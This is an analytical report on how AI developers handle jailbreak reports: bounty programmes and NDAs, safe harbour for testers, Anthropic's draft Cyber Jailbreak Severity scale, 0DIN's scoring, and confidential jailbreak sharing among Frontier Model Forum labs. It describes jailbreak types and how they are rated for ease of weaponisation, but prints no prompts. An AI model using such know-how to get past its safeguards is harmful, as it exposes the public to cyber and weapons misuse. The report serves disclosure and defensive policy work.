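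SpaceXAI has a separate address for jailbreaks. Its security file, from when the company was called xAI, lists the AI safety team's email address for jailbreaks and a HackerOne programme that pays up to $20,000 for software flaws. The file expired in June 2026, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave quoted the same arrangement in August. Barton-Cooper had reported the chemical-weapon jailbreak to that email address and received only an automated reply.

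Smaller companies are often no easier to reach. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of the policies that took a position on jailbreaks, 27% accepted reports of them, or at most 13 companies. The equivalent figures were 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction, in which an outsider copies a company's model by querying it. Companies seem more willing to accept reports of attacks on their own property or their customers' data than reports of harmful answers.

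### The cyber jailbreak programme

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced a different kind of programme, also on HackerOne, where security researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks they find in Fable 5. Anthropic had suspended the model because of a US government order over a reported cyber jailbreak, and was preparing to restore it. The company also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

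According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report to Anthropic without signing an NDA. The finder may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and is explicitly free to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports.

| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
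| Highest payment | $35,000 | $50,000 | None |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishing after a repair | Only with consent | Only with consent | Yes, once the timing is settled |
| Warning other developers | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

The freedom to warn other companies helps only if they are willing to listen. Suppose a researcher finds a cyber jailbreak that works on Fable 5 and on models from OpenAI and Google. She can report it to Anthropic and write to the other two the same day. But OpenAI's standing jailbreak bounty covers only biology, and its public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. Google would direct her to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have needed personal contacts to get findings to the right team, and few independent researchers have such contacts. Even with these contacts, Gleave's organisation finds that developers dispute the severity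 of what it reports and set their own timetable for repairs.

Anthropic's terms for cyber jailbreaks closely resemble those it already had for ordinary software flaws. In the May 2026 policy for its public security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. In its 2025 disclosure policy, it had gone further by asking finders to send a separate report to every affected AI company.

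In both policies, Anthropic also asks the finder to tell nobody about a flaw in its systems until it confirms in writing that she may. Neither policy sets a deadline for that confirmation. CERT/CC's 45-day rule exists to prevent such open-ended waits. If Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks the same way, a researcher who disagrees with it about when a repair is complete could wait a long time, even without an NDA.

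### Why biology and cyber have different terms

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. After the government's intervention, Anthropic had a strong incentive to show that it could handle cyber jailbreaks credibly, and it faced no similar crisis over biology. The timing fits this explanation, but Anthropic had begun to relax its confidentiality rules in cybersecurity before the shutdown. Quartz (2026) reported in May that partners in Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations use Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws, could now share those flaws with regulators, industry bodies and the public. The change concerned software flaws rather than jailbreaks, but it suggests that Anthropic was already adopting the customs of the security profession.

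The argument for those customs applies poorly to biology. Anthropic points out that much cyber work is dual use, because defenders and attackers need the same skills, and that the security community has long considered responsible publication of software flaws beneficial on balance. A company can patch its software once it learns of a flaw, but people can't be protected from a new pathogen in the same way, so dangerous biological information stays dangerous for much longer.

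This is a good reason to keep harmful biology answers secret, but a weaker one to stop a researcher from saying that she once found a jailbreak and that Anthropic has fixed it. That statement contains no biology, and researchers may make the same statement about a cyber jailbreak once the parties agree on the timing.

The difference over NDAs may have more to do with how the two programmes are designed. In the biology bounty, Anthropic gives participants a confidential list of questions and sometimes lets them test classifiers before release, so it has secrets of its own to protect. In the cyber programme, researchers report what they found in a product already on sale. Anthropic has not given this as its reason, and it would not explain why the cyber programme is unpaid, particularly as Anthropic included cybersecurity in its paid programme in 2024.

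The lack of payment could matter because, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has itself argued that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. The cyber programme is open to everyone but pays nothing, and the biology bounty offers money only to people accepted into it.

### The case for and against NDAs

The main argument for an NDA is that it reduces the risk of a leak while a jailbreak still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticise the present agreements, accept that this risk is serious. An NDA also keeps the test's biology questions private. If they became public, strangers would have a list of what the company's experts consider dangerous, and the company would have to write new questions. Details of the classifiers could also help attackers avoid them.

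There is some case for secrecy even after a company fixes a jailbreak, because the method may still work with different wording, and a full account could help someone build the next one. But this applies mainly to the prompt and the method. An NDA that also covers the jailbreak's existence, its general type and how long the company took to fix it protects the company from embarrassment but does very little to protect users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that current NDAs do more for developers' reputations than for the public.

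Embargoes in the software industry usually last only a few months, and the finder can still tell other affected parties in private during that time. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why researchers would accept such terms "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", perhaps without being paid. Her criticism applies most strongly to participants whose reports the company rejects, because they receive no payment but must still keep the technique secret.

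An indefinite NDA also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how safe a model is. Governments and customers cannot learn from participants how many universal jailbreaks a company has received or how quickly it fixed them. The company can publish these figures itself, but it has a commercial reason to show that its model withstands attack. It also grades the reports, so it can decide that a borderline case was not a universal jailbreak.

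The uncertainty about warning other developers may be the most harmful feature of these agreements. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms clearly allow a participant to tell a second company that its model has the same weakness, so a cautious researcher will probably say nothing. The jailbreaks that work on the most models are the most important to share, but other developers may not learn of them unless the first company passes them on.

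Some researchers may stay away altogether. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe largely hostile reactions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One user who follows the subject closely wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Others complained that participants had no recourse if OpenAI turned down their submission. Many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead. These comments do not show how many skilled testers the NDAs drive away, and some of those who post in public probably want attention more than a bounty. But a finder who would have accepted a 90-day embargo but not permanent silence has few other places to go, so the developer loses her report.

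Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep only full prompts and harmful outputs secret in the long run. It would also let researchers notify governments and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. This would preserve most of the protection against leaks, but each added recipient could leak the report, so a company might reasonably ask who else has it.

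### Testing without a safe harbour

To find a jailbreak, a tester has to try to obtain harmful output, which developers' usage policies forbid. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty have permission to do this, but independent testers usually don't, so when they report a jailbreak they also give the company evidence that they broke its rules.

The company could close her account or, in principle, sue her. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that the implied threat of a ban was enough to discourage safety research. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), none of the seven leading developers it covered gave outside researchers comprehensive protection, and companies often suspend people who report flaws.

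A safe harbour is meant to remove this fear, but Anthropic's published one has gaps for jailbreak testers. In its 2025 policy, the company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy, and it alone judges whether the research qualifies. Anthropic doesn't mention account closures in the promise. It invites people to report jailbreaks by email, but because the policy excludes adversarial testing of models, the company doesn't clearly promise to protect them for having found one.

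In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it authorise good-faith testing and agree not to take legal action over it. CyberScoop reports that the framework builds on a US Justice Department policy that gave security researchers more legal freedom, and that HackerOne had earlier pressed the department to explain how that policy applies to AI. Each company decides what people may test, according to HackerOne's documentation. The safe harbour may therefore give jailbreak testers little help if a company keeps jailbreaks out of scope.

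### Liability and unanswered reports

Developers have legal worries too. Suppose a company receives a report of a weapons jailbreak in March and doesn't fix it, and somebody uses the same jailbreak to hurt people in June. The victims' lawyers could use the report, and any internal discussion of it, as evidence that the company knew of the danger and was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that this prospect can deter developers from documenting the risks of their models. The same worry gives a company a reason not to acknowledge a report, or to accept reports only from people who have signed an NDA.

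The incentive is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that it has caused a company to ignore a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start. This shows that developers take liability seriously, but not that it leads them to ignore reports. SpaceXAI could equally have failed to answer Barton-Cooper's report because its safety team is small or disorganised.

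Ignoring a report is also a poor legal defence. The finder has a dated copy of it, and a court might think worse of a company that refused to look than of one that tried to fix the problem and failed. Answering promptly creates a record of the danger, but that record also includes what the developer did about it.

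## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A developer that responds to a jailbreak report still has to decide how urgent the repair is. If the jailbreak only gets a chatbot to swear, the repair can wait for the next version and other companies don't need to be told. If it produces working cyberattacks on request, the developer may need to repair the model within days and warn its rivals and the government. A more serious jailbreak is a reason for a longer embargo, because early publication would do more harm, but also for a shorter one, because users can't wait as long for a slow developer.

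Companies that share jailbreak reports need to rate severity in the same way. Suppose one developer treats a jailbreak as an emergency and reports it to a rival, which rates it as minor and puts off dealing with it for three months. Attackers can exploit the rival's model in the meantime. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a flaw in one developer's most serious category might barely interest another.

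For nearly two decades, software companies have had a common scale for rating flaws from 0 to 10, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US government for years based its repair deadlines mainly on these scores, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners, following the government's order over Fable 5. Anthropic wants developers and governments to be able to discuss a jailbreak's risk in consistent terms.

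### The four axes of the CJS scale

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, applies only to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A grader gives each jailbreak points on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

| Axis | What the grader estimates | Low score | High score |
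|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same (0) | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences (4) |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | A single software vulnerability (0) | Many different targets or attack types |
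| Ease of weaponisation | How much work lies between knowing the technique and having a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential (0) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full marks) |

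Capability gain depends on how much hacking knowledge the model supplies, while ease of weaponisation depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of delicate prompting and then produces attacks beyond most experts' ability would score high for gain and low for ease. Unreliable output lowers the gain. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify the real ones.

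### From points to a level

The grader adds up the points and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each level were four times as serious as the one below, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times (4 × 4 × 4) as serious as a low one.

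*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. Anthropic gives a CJS-4 rating to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks. It gives a CJS-0 rating to help with SQL injection, an old way of sending unauthorised commands to a website's database, when the material comes from common tutorials.

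Anthropic stops scoring a jailbreak if it gets zero for capability gain and rates it CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. A zero on any other axis does not have this effect. Without this rule, adding up points would overrate some harmless findings. For example, a famous prompt that gets a model to explain dozens of attacks found in beginners' textbooks would score points on three axes, because it is public, works first time and covers many tasks, but it would give attackers nothing new.

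Graders may also raise the calculated level, but they may never lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it. A narrow and unreliable jailbreak might reveal an unknown critical flaw in software that much of the world uses. The developer might be unable to fix the jailbreak for a long time, or the jailbreak might become much more dangerous when combined with another that has not yet been fixed.

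### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a component that many Java programs use to keep logs. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered it, and its CVSS score is 10, the maximum.

Anthropic imagines three scenarios in which someone jailbreaks a model to find the Log4Shell flaw, and the model does the same thing in each. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw at the time. The jailbreak then gives an attacker a capability unavailable elsewhere, so its rating is severe. The other scenario is set in the present, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

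The flaw's CVSS score is still 10, because CVSS measures the damage an attacker could do to an unpatched computer. CJS measures what the jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing options. A CJS rating can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change, and a developer that receives one from another company needs to know when the grader made it and which tools they used for comparison. The December scenarios simplify the history, since IBM dates the discovery to November 2021.

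### How publication changes the rating

Suppose a researcher spends four months finding a jailbreak and reports it to the developer in confidence. The jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability. If she then posts the method on her website, that score rises to the maximum. The increase may be enough to move the total to a higher level, although neither the model nor the jailbreak has changed.

A developer could estimate how much an embargo helps by rating each jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if the method were public. If the capability gain is zero, both ratings are CJS-0, and secrecy protects hardly anyone. If the public rating is a level higher, publication would make the jailbreak several times more serious.

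Repair deadlines should probably be based on the rating a jailbreak would receive if it were public. A confidential jailbreak rates lower because few people know about it, but a developer that delays the repair for that reason gives others more time to find the same technique.

Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear how to score a common case, a simple trick that a trusted researcher has reported in confidence. It could score 0 because she is keeping it confidential, or full marks because anyone could find it. Mitchell describes an intermediate step for techniques that testers can find with standard effort, which may fit better. It generally seems safer to grade a technique by how hard it is to find than by whether the person reporting it has promised confidentiality.

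Publishing the results of a jailbreak can make it less serious. Once a software flaw found by a jailbroken model is widely known and scanners can detect it, the jailbreak is less useful to attackers. For a cyber jailbreak, it may therefore make sense to publish the patched flaw early and the prompting method much later.

### Developers as their own graders

Developers usually grade the jailbreaks of their own models, often with unpublished rubrics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers gain by understating severity. A finder who cannot see the rubric has little basis for disputing the rating.

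A published scale makes biased grading easier to spot, and the rule against lowering a level removes one way to bias a grade. But a developer that wants a low rating can still get one by giving zero for capability gain, which ends the scoring. That score depends on a judgement about what attackers could already do, which is the most important judgement in the procedure and one in which Anthropic has a stake. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could reproduce the behaviour that led to the order over Fable 5. The same finding would probably produce a zero under CJS. Anthropic may well have been right, but governments would have more reason to believe an assessment from someone else.

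Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting finders appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. The expert would need to see the harmful output, so one more person could leak it. In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do the grading.

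The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies it applies to will lack credibility. It would prefer one run by a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used software-security guidance. OWASP has been developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers many kinds of AI flaw and had reached version 0.8 by the summer. Its founding members include people from US government agencies, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The newsletter's author is also a founding member, so the recommendation is not neutral.

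An industry group may instead come to control the rules. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own CVSS-style system. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the four CJS axes. In the same month, Anthropic's page still described CJS as an "early draft". A Forum standard could get rival developers to use the same terms, but the companies being graded would still write the rules.

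### The moving baseline

Capability gain is measured against a baseline of what attackers can do without the jailbreak. Before CJS appeared, developers had not agreed how to set this baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this an open question, and the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) added that an advanced cyber capability may later become an ordinary part of defensive work.

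The hardest part is deciding whether other companies' poorly protected models, such as Grok 4.5, count as tools that attackers already have. If graders count a jailbroken Grok, a jailbreak of a much better protected model scores zero for any task that Grok can also do, so one developer's carelessness lowers the ratings of jailbreaks of everyone's models. If graders count only what Grok does with its safeguards working, they ignore the jailbroken version, which attackers can obtain very easily. Anthropic's phrase "comparable publicly deployed resources" could support either reading.

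If a transferable jailbreak works on four equally capable models, each developer could argue that its own model adds nothing because attackers could use the other three. All four developers would then rate the jailbreak CJS-0, although it unlocks a dangerous capability on all four models. To avoid this, graders would have to exclude from the baseline any capability that attackers get only by using the same jailbreak on another model.

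Measuring only what a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do is reasonable for deciding whether to keep it secret. It is a poor way to decide whether to fix it, because each developer could leave its own model vulnerable on the grounds that the others are vulnerable too. A group that uses CJS to set embargoes would therefore need another rule for deciding what its members must fix.

Research cited by Resilient Cyber found that choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since dropped CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines. CVSS scores leave out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected computer is exposed to them. CJS covers part of this through ease of weaponisation and discoverability, but it has no axis for whether a jailbreak is already being misused or for what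 the model can access. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

### 0DIN's score and the gap in biology

CJS also doesn't score how many companies a jailbreak affects. Its breadth score counts tasks and targets, so a jailbreak that works on one company's model can rate as high as one that works on models from five companies. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the independent bounty 0DIN, describes JEF, a score from 0 to 10 that combines how many models and vendors a technique affects, how easily an attacker can adapt it to other subjects, and how dangerous the output is. The number of vendors is probably the most useful of these for a group deciding whom to warn.

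0DIN assesses output by testing whether a technique gets a model to produce particular forbidden material. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* lists seven test topics: two illegal drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax, misuse of gene editing, the text of Harry Potter and copyrighted material in general. Each test scores how much prohibited content the model produces, from 0 to 100. 0DIN accepts anthrax results for its bounty at 70% or above. Registered researchers can run the tests themselves before submitting, whereas participants in Anthropic's biology bounty depend on an internal rubric.

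The two scales treat public information differently. Suppose every newspaper review of the theatre's whodunnit has named the murderer, and a visitor gets the chatbot to name him. The answer would score zero on a CJS-style scale because the visitor has learned nothing new. 0DIN's tests would count it in full, much as they count passages of Harry Potter that anyone can find in a library. 0DIN's method avoids arguments about the baseline, but it can give a high score to output that helps nobody do harm.

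CJS covers only cybersecurity, which is not among 0DIN's seven topics, so the two scales cannot be used to check each other's assessment of the same harmful output. Biology in particular lacks a shared scale comparable to CJS. 0DIN assigns different weights to signs of dangerous content, which can show that an answer covers the right subjects but presumably not that its instructions would work. The ranking in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* covers biology but rates whole models, not single jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for severity scales in other fields with catastrophic risks and name BioTIER as a standard that developers could draw on.

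Developers could not copy CJS for biology without changes. A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell rates zero today because scanners already detect the flaw, and those scanners help defenders as well as attackers. If instructions for a dangerous pathogen became widely available, the capability gain from a jailbreak would also fall to zero, but the danger would remain. A biology scale would need some way to keep such output from counting as merely informational.

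It would also be harder to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rubrics detailed enough for an expert to tell whether a report qualifies, but a very detailed biology rubric could point attackers to the most useful information. A developer could publish the criteria for each level and keep the test questions secret, as Anthropic does with the questions in its biology bounty.

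## Confidential exchange between competing labs

A shared severity scale helps only if companies pass jailbreaks to one another. They do this mainly through a confidential agreement among the six American companies in the Frontier Model Forum. Members choose what to contribute, nobody outside the group sees it, and the public knows little about the results.

### The agreement of March 2025

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, every member signed the agreement after the companies' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what they could exchange and what legal protection they needed. The agreement covers three categories of information.

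| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it | Possible attackers, their methods, technical traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, models that act autonomously |

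One incident can produce information in all three categories. Suppose a lab catches somebody using a jailbreak to make its model write attack code. The prompt reveals a vulnerability, and the user's account details are evidence of a threat. If the lab didn't know that its model could write such code, it has also discovered a capability of concern. It could tell the other members about the prompt and keep the rest to itself.

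The Frontier Model Forum deliberately kept the agreement narrow. It concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats, so it probably doesn't cover a jailbreak that produces insults or fraudulent emails. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams who work on these threats and spares them large numbers of irrelevant reports.

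The same brief lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security, so a member presumably may not use a rival's jailbreak to sell its own products. A member may use what it receives to strengthen its safeguards, look for the same weakness in its own systems, or generate artificial training data that closes a known gap. This last use is probably the most valuable for jailbreaks, because it lets a lab apply Peng and colleagues' rapid repair method.

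### What members have exchanged

Before the agreement, the Forum briefed its members on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published, and it helped notify researchers at the other companies. This carried little risk because the jailbreaks were already public. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had also exchanged security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols, and that the Forum's legal and technical systems kept the exchange confidential, protected intellectual property and ensured compliance with antitrust law. Members also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for prompts that could serve harmless or harmful ends.

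A repository is a collection, so at least some members have shared more than single reports. A collection's usefulness depends on its variety.

In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them. It was still planning to try voluntary sharing with other leading AI companies and to explore exchanges with governments.

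### What outsiders cannot see

The Forum has not published the agreement's text. Outsiders don't know how many jailbreaks members have shared, how many of those worked on a second company's model, or how long the repairs took. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary, which suggests that no member has to share anything, but the text could contain narrower duties, such as repairing a serious flaw after hearing of it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, concluded in late 2025 that details of the agreement's implementation and use "are unclear".

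Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A repository of working jailbreaks would be very useful to attackers, and companies will describe their failures more frankly if they don't expect the press to report them. Publishing the number of jailbreaks each company reported would also penalise honesty, because a lab that reported twenty would look less safe than one that reported none.

These reasons don't justify withholding every figure. Without published figures, governments and customers have to take the Forum's word that the exchange works, and the Forum has an interest in saying so. Group-wide totals wouldn't reveal any methods. The most informative would be the number of distinct techniques, the share that worked on at least one recipient's model, and the typical time taken to fix them. A raw count of prompts would be misleading, since a member could inflate it with near-copies.

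Even totals can help attackers when a group has only six members. If the Forum announced in June that one member had still not fixed a critical jailbreak, an attacker would have only six companies to try. The Forum could reduce this risk by publishing annual figures that leave out unrepaired jailbreaks until the following year, but this would delay the news the public most needs.

The agreement's rules seem less sensitive than the reports shared under it. An attacker would probably not benefit from knowing whether members have to acknowledge a report within three days.

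### OpenAI's policy on other people's software

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers a related activity, reporting flaws that the company finds in other organisations' software. A security engineer reviews each finding before OpenAI reports it privately. OpenAI usually publishes only with the recipient's consent and doesn't commit to a fixed deadline. It may publish without consent in some situations, such as when attackers are already using the flaw or the recipient doesn't respond. It may also inform bodies that handle vulnerability reports, such as CISA.

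The policy covers open-source and commercial software but doesn't mention jailbreaks or other labs' models. A rival's chatbot is arguably commercial software, but the policy's details are better suited to ordinary software bugs. OpenAI looks for flaws by reviewing code, which it cannot do with a rival's closed model, and by examining products that its own staff use. Its reports typically identify the affected versions and the type of damage, such as corrupted memory. An OpenAI employee who found a jailbreak while using Claude might be able to report it under this policy, but it contains no clear instruction to do so.

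The confidential agreement may fill this gap for fellow members of the Forum. The policy leaves open what OpenAI would do if a jailbreak of its own model also worked on Grok, whose developer, SpaceXAI, doesn't belong to the Forum. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy at any time, so even the software rules are a non-binding statement of intent.

### Why a lab might warn a rival, or stay silent

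Suppose a lab finds a universal jailbreak in its own model and fixes the vulnerability within a week. The lab suspects that the technique also works on a rival's model, but the rival's usage policy may forbid testing it. If the lab says nothing, the rival stays vulnerable and may look worse by comparison.

The lab still has selfish reasons to warn its rival. If somebody uses the rival's model to cause a disaster, governments may restrict every lab, and customers may lose confidence in all of them. The lab might also want the rival to warn it next time. Sharing becomes less risky for the lab once it has fixed its own model, because a leak would then mostly endanger other companies' users.

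However, reporting a jailbreak to a rival takes staff time and legal review, reveals that the reporting lab's safeguards failed, and spares the rival the work of finding the weakness itself. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. It wants governments to ensure that joining an exchange doesn't automatically oblige companies to report incidents to them, because that obligation would lead companies to share less. Some labs may be reluctant even to receive jailbreaks because they fear liability.

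In an invented example of how these motives interact, two labs each find one jailbreak a year that works on both their models. A lab gains 10 points from receiving the other's jailbreak. It loses 2 by sending its own but gains back 1, because a safer rival makes an industry-wide scandal less likely.

| | Lab B shares | Lab B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A shares | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets −1, B gets 10 |
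| Lab A stays silent | A gets 10, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

The labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Lab A does better by staying silent whatever Lab B does. It gets 10 instead of 9 if B shares, and 0 instead of −1 if B doesn't. Lab B faces the same choice, so both stay silent and get 0, although each would have got 9 if both had shared.

### Reciprocity, membership and a neutral host

Repeating the exchange can change the result. Suppose each lab shares every year until the other fails to, and then stops for good. A lab that withholds its jailbreak this year gains 1 but loses 9 in every later year. With these numbers, sharing is the better choice as long as the lab thinks the exchange has more than a 10% chance of continuing from each year to the next.

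Confidential exchange only works if labs can tell when one of them is holding back. With jailbreaks they usually can't, because a lab that hides a jailbreak looks exactly like a lab that found none. The others may become suspicious if someone later publishes a technique that one lab's model already blocks, but a good classifier sometimes blocks techniques its developer has never seen.

Whether a lab gains from sharing also depends on the size of the group. In a group of six, one report reaches five rivals. If each safer rival is worth 1 to the sender, it gains 5 and loses 2, so it benefits from sharing even if no other lab shares in return. But the loss probably grows with the number of recipients, as any of them could leak the report or use it to embarrass the sender. A lab that expects to lose more than 5 will not share.

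Labs also differ in how much they have to offer. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok and Gemini were far easier to jailbreak than Claude and GPT. A jailbreak that defeats Claude may well be new to Google, but most of the Gemini jailbreaks Google could offer in return would not work on Claude. A rule that members receive only as much as they contribute would therefore exclude the developers whose users most need protection. A group could instead send severe jailbreaks to every affected developer and keep the rest of its material for members who contribute.

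Some of these developers do not belong to the Forum. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that SpaceXAI systematically shared information about model failures with other companies. Admitting SpaceXAI would protect Grok's users only if the company responded better to reports than it did to Barton-Cooper's. Otherwise, it would only add another place from which a jailbreak could leak. The Forum could sensibly require SpaceXAI to name a contact who answers reports before it joins.

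A neutral host could remove the sender's name and any hints about unreleased products, pass the jailbreak on, and record who contributes and who only receives. The sender wouldn't always stay anonymous, because a transcript often shows which model produced it. The Forum is the obvious host, but it hasn't said whether it keeps such a record, and the companies that would have to trust the record founded the Forum. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. That body could also host the exchange, but it would be no more independent of the companies than the Forum is.

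### Sharing data on attempts to copy models

Labs seem more willing to cooperate when they are the victims. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum about Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models. In this technique, called adversarial distillation, the copier sends a model huge numbers of questions, against its developer's terms of service, and trains a new model on the answers.

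Distillation takes business directly from a lab, while the harm from a jailbreak falls mainly on the public. Data about distillation are also less embarrassing to share, since they describe what an outsider did and don't necessarily reveal a failure of the lab's safeguards. If labs have been quicker to exchange these data, that is weak evidence of their willingness to exchange jailbreaks.

The two exchanges need different information as well. CNAS has suggested that labs share suspicious account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which lets two companies check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Hashes would do little against jailbreaks, because changing a single word produces a different code. A lab that wants to train a classifier needs the prompt itself, or at least the method,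 so the lab sharing it has to trust a rival with much more sensitive material.

Cooperation on distillation has also been limited. Just Security quotes Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, as testifying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it.

### The antitrust concern

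Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or otherwise restrain competition. Regulators are wary of competitors exchanging information, because this can help them coordinate without a formal agreement. US courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Public safety is a weak defence under this test. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that a Supreme Court ruling may prevent courts from considering it at all.

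A prompt and its success rate contain nothing about prices or customers, so exchanging them seems fairly safe. The accompanying message might be riskier, because a researcher who writes that the jailbreak also works on "the model we're releasing in March" tells a competitor the release date. The risk grows if companies also make joint decisions, such as agreeing that nobody will release a new model until everyone has fixed the flaw.

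This may explain why the Forum's members could exchange jailbreak repositories but avoided discussing how to counter distillation. A lab that receives a jailbreak can fix its own model without consulting anyone. Stopping distillation might require several labs to jointly ban a customer or restrict access to their models, which looks much more like an agreement to limit competition.

Legal review can delay even a lawful exchange. Just Security argues that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs directly, and that the prospect of a long review discourages busy researchers from asking. If a rival needs ten days to repair its model, as in the earlier worked example, a two-week legal review before it is warned would extend its users' exposure from ten days to 24.

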